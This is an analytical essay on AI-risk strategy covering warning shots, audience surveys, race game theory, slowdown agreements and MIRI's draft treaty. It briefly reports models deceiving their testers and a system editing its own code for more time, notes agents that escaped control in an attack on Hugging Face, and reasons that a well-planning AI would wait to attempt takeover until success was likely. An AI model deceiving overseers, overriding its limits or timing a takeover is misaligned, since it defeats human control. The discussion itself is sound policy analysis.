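Many people hope that a warning shot would alert the public to the danger of AI. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in November 2023 that people probably wouldn't need a large one. He wrote that many accounts of AI risk assume an "inattentive humanity" that ignores AI until it is too late. In one such story, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Barnett thought this implausible because people understand oil spills, whereas the virus would be the result of a new technology that was getting more powerful every year. He pointed out that in 2023, before AI had done much damage, the US president issued an order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit and Congress held hearings.

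He expected rules to become stricter as AI became more capable and more widely used. He estimated a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. He worried most that governments would act hastily and write bad rules.

In *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly the opposite. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. Society then gets used to dismissing it, so the alarm is hard to raise again once the technology has improved and the danger is real.

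They list incidents that people once said would count as warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a system from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. They concede that these systems were weak, and that nobody knows whether the models were really deceiving anyone or acting out a role. But they say the world did nothing, so to change much, a warning would have to be far more blatant. Such a warning might never come, or it might come too late or lead to a confused response. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2017 that institutions that mishandle one clear warning seldom become competent when the next one arrives.

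The two views lead to different expectations:

| What to watch | If Barnett is right | If Yudkowsky and Soares are right |
|---|---|---|
| A second incident as serious as the first | At least as strong a response | A weaker response |
| AI improves but nothing goes wrong | Concern and regulation still grow | People relax |
| A system crosses a line people once called alarming | Governments tighten the rules | People decide that the line didn't matter |
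| News coverage fades | New rules mostly survive | Governments weaken or forget them |

The record since 2023 doesn't fully support either view. A new American president revoked the order on AI safety in January 2025, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's entry in the last row of the table. But California and New York have since passed laws on the most advanced AI, and after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, other companies searched their own systems for similar breaches.

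If small incidents dull concern, it may take a much bigger disaster to make people respond. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first incident has a severity of 1, each later one is twice as severe as the last, and society responds when severity reaches 10. It responds to the fifth incident, which has a severity of 16. Now suppose that each ignored incident raises the level needed by 50%. Society doesn't respond until the tenth incident, which has a severity of 512. If anything above 300 is beyond recovery, that is too late. If each ignored incident more than doubles the level needed, society never responds.

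AI systems might also affect whether a warning comes, because a system that plans well would wait until a takeover attempt was likely to work. If it waited for a 60% chance of success and judged that chance correctly, no more than 40% of such first attempts would fail and give people a warning. A reckless system that tried with a 5% chance would nearly always fail. Good warnings are therefore most likely to come from systems that plan badly or never intended a takeover, and sceptics can most easily dismiss those incidents.

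Officials may not need a disaster to understand a danger that could kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously on the word of physicists, years before anybody had exploded one. But they responded by trying to build the bomb before their enemies did, so taking a danger seriously doesn't guarantee a response that makes people safer.

### What happens when people hear the argument

If people can learn from argument, they don't have to wait for an incident. The Harvard event of 11 March 2026 gives some evidence of what argument can do. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. The audience answered the same questions in anonymous surveys before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed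 both.

Among the 89 people, the mean estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose by about 6 percentage points, to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change.

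| Familiarity with the subject | People | Gave a higher risk afterwards | Gave a lower risk afterwards | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | None | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | None | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, and their confidence in their answers also rose most. These figures fit both a worried reader's conclusion that people accept the argument once they hear it and a sceptic's that it works best on people who don't yet know the objections. The fall among the experts comes from just two people.

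The study has several other weaknesses. Everyone had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already at 93%. About half of the roughly 180 people present didn't complete both surveys. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study. There was no comparison group, so some people may have given higher answers because they could tell what the event was meant to show. Nobody surveyed them again a month later. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can shift what interested newcomers report straight afterwards. We can't tell from it whether they became more willing to voice their concern to a colleague or a member of parliament, which a cascade requires.

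A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed more than 10,000 people different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. This weakens the common objection that talk of extinction crowds out other problems. However, the participants only read a few headlines in a survey, while real news reaches people over months, alongside rebuttals and their friends' opinions.

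### Whether AI will improve or damage shared judgement

By the time an intelligence explosion starts, many people will be asking AI systems what to think of it. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

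Persuasion can bring people closer to the truth. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model that offered counterevidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An AI model can answer each person's particular objection, which a newspaper article can't. But in a study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Companies and governments could use the same methods to warn people about AI or to keep them calm.

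MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably improve people's reasoning overall. They expect AI to make facts and arguments easy to check, and to earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. They also expect users to prefer honest models. A pessimist could reply that rapid change could cause an epistemic collapse, in which people no longer share any way of deciding what is true. A fact-checker helps only people who agree about what counts as evidence. During an intelligence explosion, some people might accept whatever an AI system told them while others rejected all of it as manipulation, and the two groups would have no way to settle their disagreement. Many users also seem to like models that flatter them already.

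Trust based on a track record is especially hard to build when progress is fast. Suppose companies replace their models every three months, and a model's typical forecast takes a year to prove right or wrong. By the time people know how good a model was, companies will have replaced it four times. People would then have to assume that the newest model is as honest as the one whose record they know, and alignment researchers are unsure whether that is true.

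People could still check many everyday claims, so a total collapse of shared knowledge seems an extreme prediction. But a slowdown could fail long before that if people disagreed about whether AI research was accelerating. Few of them could check this, and the AI systems they consulted would mostly come from the companies accelerating it. AI could warn people effectively and still leave them unable to act together. If it convinced 70% of the public in millions of separate conversations, then, like the members of parliament who each received a private letter, each person would know only what one chatbot had told them, and not that others were convinced too.

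## When alarm makes the danger worse

People who share a fear can act on it in ways that make things worse. A company that fears AI might slow down, but it might also speed up to stay ahead of a less careful rival. In some game-theory models of this choice, everyone is safer knowing less.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$ and otherwise works.

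| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | $1-e$ |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

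Suppose two teams have $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level $s$, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon$. Winning is worth $s$ more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by $s\varepsilon$. But its AI is also riskier in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and the loss are equal when $s$ is one half, and at any higher level each team has an incentive to lower its safety.

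The chance of disaster is therefore 50%. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, when both could have had 0.5 by taking full precautions. With $n$ teams, the safety level is

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability. A weak team expects to lose the race, so it gives up little by taking risks, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. In the two-team example, a team with capability $x$ chooses a safety level of $x/2$. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

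If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader bases its safety level, $s$, on its lead, $\Delta$. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must choose a safety level below $s - \Delta$. When $e = 1$, a leader that sets $s$ equal to $\Delta$ is secure, because the runner-up could overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. Any more caution would invite a challenge. More generally, the leader's safety level is $\Delta/e$, so a close race is very dangerous.

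These are the chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. If teams know about themselves, whether it helps to know about their rivals too depends on enmity. It helps in the bottom row. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

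In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies now compare their models on public tests, so they are probably much closer to the right-hand column.

### Luck, missiles and Sputnik

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by $k$, its chance of winning is

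$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-mk}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 73% when $m$ is 10 and 99% when $m$ is 50.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state little, so it keeps its precautions. Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a lead in capability counts for more. When capabilities are public, rivals who find that they are far apart relax, while rivals who find that they are close cut corners. In one worked case with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6, and it is safer below that. At $m = 6$, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

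The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 fits the dangerous case. The Americans saw that they were narrowly behind and hurried their own satellite into orbit four months later. The missile race went wrong because of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile numbers, hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the US built missiles as fast as it could. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since anyone looking for examples that fit can find some.

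Losing teams can also cause disasters, for example if an AI system escapes during testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when this is possible, because each gets less of the benefit from its own precautions. If both teams in the first example contributed equally to the risk, their safety level would fall from 50% to 25%.

### Knowing who is ahead and knowing what could go wrong

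In both models, the teams already know exactly how dangerous the technology is and learn only who is ahead. So what Armstrong and colleagues call the "curse of too much information" doesn't count against telling people that AI might kill them. On that point, Emery-Xu and colleagues find the opposite effect, with expected safety rising, or at least not falling, as the average harm a disaster would do to the states increases.

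A small change to the 2013 model shows how much this could matter. Let a disaster be worth $-D$ instead of 0. A team that cuts corners now has more to lose, while the benefit of overtaking a rival stays the same. For teams that don't know their capabilities, the safety level becomes

$$s = \frac{\mu(1+D)}{en}.$$

Alarm about AI can raise three of these quantities. People may decide that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, which raises $D$. They may also decide that whoever wins will dominate everyone else, which raises $e$, or start a new company because they don't trust the existing ones, which raises $n$. The figures below are invented and assume $\mu = 1$.

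| What the alarm does | $D$ | $e$ | Teams | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 37.5% |
| Makes disaster look worse | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Makes losing look worse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Brings in a third team | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 58% |
| All three | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 53% |

A warning that is true and that people take seriously can thus leave everyone worse off than silence would have.

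Real people may also respond less to danger than the formula assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers for a simple race. In each round, a player chose safe development and moved forward one step, or unsafe development and moved one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

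In a planned comparison, the researchers found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups in how often people chose unsafe development. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. Being ahead tended to make them more careful, and falling behind made them less so. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

This suggests that a company's position in the race could affect its behaviour more than the size of the danger does. But the researchers looked for the effect of falling behind only after their original hypotheses had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment. Unsafe players also risked only a setback to themselves, and people might behave differently if a reckless choice could ruin everyone.

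### Fear as a reason to start an AI company

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". They founded OpenAI with others later that year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the two had agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would.

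Musk gave a more personal reason in court in April 2026. He said OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had lost a power struggle and now runs a competing company. The 2015 email is better evidence than the testimony because its author wasn't trying to win a lawsuit.

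Fear of a rival's AI also shaped what came next. In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. A year later, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him they shared his worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but said his own demands for control could make him a dictator too. Musk left in 2018 and later founded xAI. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports that by July 2023, he and Altman were both warning that AI could wipe out humanity while racing each other to build a superintelligent system that wouldn't.

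Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explains that its founders expected AI's impact to rival that of the industrial revolution and weren't confident it would go well. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, but later pushed it. Whether or not they gave that impression, Anthropic is now one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

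Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that even Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. But Yudkowsky's early influence didn't all come from alarm. He at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, according to a summary of Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*.

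It is harder to say what would have happened without the fear. Google was already working on AI, and after ChatGPT showed in 2022 how popular chatbots could be, the prospect of profit alone would have attracted competitors. Alarm probably made the race start earlier and with more competitors, though nobody can say by how much.

The founders might answer that a careful new company lowers the risk if it wins. That is possible, but only if it is likely enough to win to offset the competitive pressure it adds. Suppose two companies each have a 37.5% chance of causing a disaster if they win. A third enters and keeps its own risk at 10%, but the extra competition raises the others' risk to 50% each. The newcomer then needs more than a 31% chance of winning to reduce the total risk. If competition also weakens its own precautions and raises its risk to 30%, it needs more than a 62% chance.

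In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even if they expect it to do more harm than good. Executives can therefore be sincere about the danger and keep racing. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed.

### How talk of decisive power leads states to race

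Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that believes this will treat losing the race as a catastrophe, whatever it thinks about alignment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most influential American version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He took the danger of losing control seriously but also argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", a claim that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. He reasoned that governments convinced enough to worry about safety would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan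 Project to reach AGI first. It might well have made the same recommendation without his essay, since the two countries were already competing over chips.

A serious argument for a crash programme is that a leader with a comfortable lead can be careful. In the 2013 model, with $e = 1$ and public capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the leader's safety is only 10%. If a national programme raised the leader's capability to 0.9 and the rival did nothing, the leader's safety would rise to 40%. But a rival that saw the programme would probably start its own. If that raised the rival's capability to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall back to 10%, and both countries would have less time to prepare. Soviet leaders made the similar mistake of expecting the Americans to give up in the 1950s.

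*Safety Not Guaranteed* offers some support for Aschenbrenner's side. In its model, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, as long as that state isn't very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Neither condition describes the United States and China very well.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan begins by asking why both countries are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's reasoning would explain this if recognising AGI's danger always went with recognising its power, but one belief can be stronger than the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage and the risk of catastrophe as separate quantities, and argues that a large enough risk could lead countries to adopt a moratorium out of self-interest. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that companies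 facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits would rather stop, but only if their rivals stop too.

### False alarms and hopelessness

A common worry is that people stop believing repeated warnings. Anthropic concedes that almost everyone who has called their own work one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong, "often laughably so". People have good reason to discount such claims, and that reason grows stronger each time one proves wrong.

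The more likely someone said a catastrophe was within a given period, the more credibility they should lose if the period passes without one. Suppose you think it equally likely that the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next three years is 15%, as Christiano estimated in September 2026, or zero. If three years pass without one, your confidence in his figure should fall only from 50% to 46%. If he had said 90%, your confidence should fall to 9%. People who warn about AI can therefore protect their credibility by giving a probability and a date, and by not sounding surer than they are. This won't help much with listeners who remember the warning but not the probability or date.

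Warnings can also do harm when people believe them. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that the Soviet lead in missiles was imaginary. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Anyone who wants a rapid response to AI should ask how a country would reverse it if the alarm turned out to be false.

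Frightened people may also give up. People decide whether to act partly by multiplying what is at stake by the chance that acting will help. If a warning doubles what they think is at stake but cuts their estimate of that chance to a quarter of what it was, it halves their reason to act. Telling people that AI will almost certainly kill them and that nobody can stop it could have this effect.

Hopelessness doesn't always make people passive, however. In his email, Altman started from the belief that nobody could stop AI and concluded that he should help build it. Players who fell behind in the race experiment took more risks. But despair of *winning* can make people safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to enter a race they would lose.

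*Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends that advocates explain what countries would gain by cooperating as well as what they would lose by racing. The advice is sensible if despair comes from seeing no alternative, but it could backfire if advocates make cooperation sound easier than it is and the first attempt fails.

### Distraction and salesmanship

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as an example of critics' view that existential risk should be pushed aside. If attention is limited, discussing extinction leaves less time for problems such as biased software or lost jobs.

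The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against this objection overall, though critics can point to one result. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024. In the first, people who read headlines about catastrophe became slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, such readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than people who had read no headlines, but rated these harms 0.36 points more likely. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, though the difference in impact ratings came very close. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no clear change in either rating.

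*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that individuals usually worry about both extinction and AI's present harms, but institutions may be different. A parliamentary committee with ten days for AI hearings can't spend all ten on extinction and also examine hiring software. The experiments measured what readers thought, not how legislators spent their time or how funders spent their money.

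Critics also suspect the companies' motives for raising the alarm. An essay in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that companies find it cheaper to talk about a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already do. A company about to sell shares has a further motive, because investors who hear that its product could end civilisation may think mainly about how powerful the product must be.

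The private emails suggest that Altman and Musk meant their early warnings. They were writing about dangerous AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and the 2017 exchange about an AGI dictatorship took place years before the company had a popular product. That doesn't show that every warning since has been sincere, and executives' interests can shape their views without anyone lying. Outsiders can mostly avoid having to judge sincerity by giving more weight to evidence that doesn't come from companies selling AI, such as what independent investigators found after the attack on Hugging Face.

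Hype can be harmful even when it is sincere. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress make winning a race look more decisive, which encourages states to cut corners. Their example was excitement about language models, which they contrasted with experts' belief that transformative AI was still decades away. Those models then improved much faster than most experts expected, which weakens the example and shows how difficult it is to tell hype from an accurate forecast in advance.

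### Which recognition makes people safer

Alarm is most likely to raise the risk when people conclude that the first to build superintelligence will rule everyone else, especially if they also hear that a rival is only a few months behind. The risk is most likely to fall when people understand that a disaster would destroy the winner too, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent one. Incident reports and failed safety tests can spread this understanding without revealing to rivals much about who is ahead. It also helps if each side knows that the other is frightened.

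Some facts belong to both groups. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI couldn't control its agents, but it also showed how good those agents were at hacking. After a report that AI is doing most of a company's research, the public would learn that an intelligence explosion might be starting, and competitors would conclude that they had to hurry. Publishing only industry-wide totals would reduce this problem, but with so few leading companies, rivals might still guess whose research had sped up.

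An official who accepts that a rapid transition is under way, but not that it is dangerous, has a good reason to fund a faster national programme. Evidence of speed is also easier to find than evidence of danger, because companies publish test scores with every new model, while many of the models' failures stay in internal logs. Officials are therefore likely to be convinced of the speed first, and may commit to a race before they have seen much evidence of the danger.

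## Whether companies and countries that see the danger can slow down together

Even officials who accept both the speed and the danger of the AI transition must decide whether to slow down without knowing whether their rivals will. How much fear it would take to make them slow down depends on what they think the winner of a race would get.

### A slowdown game

Suppose two players, who could be companies or countries, are competing for a prize worth 1 in total. All the numbers in this game are invented. If both slow down, they split the prize equally and run a 5% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect $0.95/2 = 0.475$. If only one races, it takes the whole prize, but the risk of catastrophe is $q$. Racing then pays unless

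$$1 - q < 0.475,$$

which means unless $q$ is above about 53%. A player could believe that racing ends in catastrophe half the time and still race.

Now suppose the winner takes only 60% of the prize and the loser gets the rest. A lone racer can expect $0.6(1-q)$, which is less than 0.475 once $q$ is above about 21%. A leader who thinks the winner takes everything will therefore accept much more danger before holding back than one who expects the prize to be split. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

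Here are one player's expected payoffs when $q$ is 30% and the winner takes 60%, assuming the risk is the same whether one player races or both do:

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.475 | 0.28 |
| **Race** | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Each player does better by slowing if the other slows, and by racing if the other races. Once both are slowing or both are racing, neither can gain by changing course alone. Two players who fully accept that the risk is 30% can therefore keep racing as long as each expects the other to.

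To break out of this, each player needs some assurance about the other. If $p$ is the chance that the rival slows, slowing pays when

$$0.475p + 0.28(1-p) > 0.42p + 0.35(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above 56%. If $q$ were 60%, a 15% chance would be enough, so more fear can partly make up for less trust. But if the winner took everything, even players who put the risk at 60% would need to be 73% sure of each other.

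Fear on one side isn't enough to make both sides slow down. With the 60–40 split, a player who puts the risk at only 10% does better by racing no matter what the rival does, so a frightened rival who knows this will race too.

The leader has a further reason to refuse. Suppose it would win 80% of the time if both raced for the whole prize. It can then expect $0.8(1-q)$ from racing, which is better than an equal share of a safe outcome unless $q$ is above about 41%. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A president with that view would find it easier to sign an agreement that let the leader keep most of its advantage. If the leader kept 80% of the prize when both slowed, it could expect 0.76, which is better than what it could expect if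 both raced whenever $q$ is above 5%.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff in the table, and the world remains in danger because its rival is still racing. This makes a promise to slow down alone hard to keep.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. It included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a new version dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

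This doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders had stopped worrying. Seven months later, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The pledge became harder to keep once rivals were close and a pause was no longer a remote possibility.

Under the new condition, a company will pause only when it has a clear lead. If two companies with this policy are level, neither will pause, even though a close race is the most dangerous kind. A promise to pause if named rivals also do so would work better. A company that made this promise would not have to pause while its rivals kept racing, and its offer could prompt theirs. Each company would still want proof that the others had stopped.

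Anthropic says in its defence that competing lets it improve the industry, because rivals copy responsible practices that attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this strategy also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, in which case the benefit of spreading them would not make up for the faster race.

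Reed quotes Geoffrey Irving, who opposed Yudkowsky in the August 2026 debate, as saying that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough for a slowdown, including the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and potentially some people in China. If so, broad recognition isn't strictly necessary. But these people answer to investors, voters or party colleagues, and any of them could be replaced. A private agreement among them would be as easy to abandon as Anthropic's pledge was. Public recognition would therefore matter more for making a slowdown hard to abandon than for starting one.

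### What could make a promise believable

Verification can assure each side that the other is slowing down too. Some methods, such as watching construction by satellite, don't require the rival's consent, but others do. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work, then gives an overview of both kinds of method for the general public.

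| Tool | What the other side learns | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | How much training a rival could do | Smuggling chips or building a hidden site |
| Inspections | Whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one | Moving the work to chips the inspectors don't know about |
| Limits on training | Exactly which training runs break the agreement | Finding methods that get more from a permitted run |
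| Penalties | That cheating would cost more than it gains | Betting that nobody will impose them |

With good verification and penalties, even players who doubt the danger might keep an agreement. Suppose a player puts $q$ at 10% and expects the winner to take everything, so that racing in secret is worth 0.9 and keeping the agreement is worth 0.475. If the others catch a cheat with probability $d$ and leave it with nothing, cheating is worth $0.9(1-d)$, and a detection chance of about 47% is enough to deter cheating. Detection deters much less if the only penalty is that the other side starts racing again. A cheat who is caught can then still expect 0.45, so detection has to be about 94% certain.

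No single detection method has to be very reliable. Four independent methods that each catch 30% of cheats would together catch 76%. But if a well-hidden site could escape all four, together they might catch little more than 30%.

Training an AI model is hard to observe, like the underground nuclear tests that the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out. But the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are easier to detect. Ideally, inspectors should reveal whether each side is keeping to the limits without revealing who is ahead, because in models of AI races where teams' capabilities are hidden, learning that the race is close can make teams cut corners on safety.

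### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible.

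The draft sets limits on training by the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than $10^{22}$ | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose training took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure that governments could change later. People could keep using existing models and developing AI for particular purposes, such as driving cars.

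To enforce the limits, countries would first have to find the chips. Intelligence and police agencies would trace sales, watch electricity use, follow up tips from whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the larger clusters. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.

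Asking owners to register their chips voluntarily would be easier, but Scher and colleagues expect it to fail because each side would assume the other was hiding some. Counting only new chips would omit the existing stock, which is already large enough to be dangerous.

The draft's most controversial part is that it also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. Under the draft, governments would therefore ban work on better general-purpose AI and check compliance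 through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Enforcement may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

An intelligence explosion would leave hardly any time to negotiate. If software improved ten times as fast as it does now, after three months one chip could do work that had previously needed 16. The draft has to be in force before that happens, or its limits will be out of date before inspectors have found the chips.

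Export controls on chips and the machines that make them would prevent countries outside the agreement from building their own superintelligence. Governments could respond to violations with diplomacy, visa bans and sanctions, and then with stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. The draft does not specify these stronger measures, which could include sabotage or an attack, so enforcing the agreement against a nuclear power could itself start a war. The threat would be less credible against China or the United States than against a weak country.

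The draft has other weak points, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge several of them:

- Because it lets countries keep their chips, a government that openly walked out might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take it a decade or more.
- A method that needed far less computing power would make the training limits useless.
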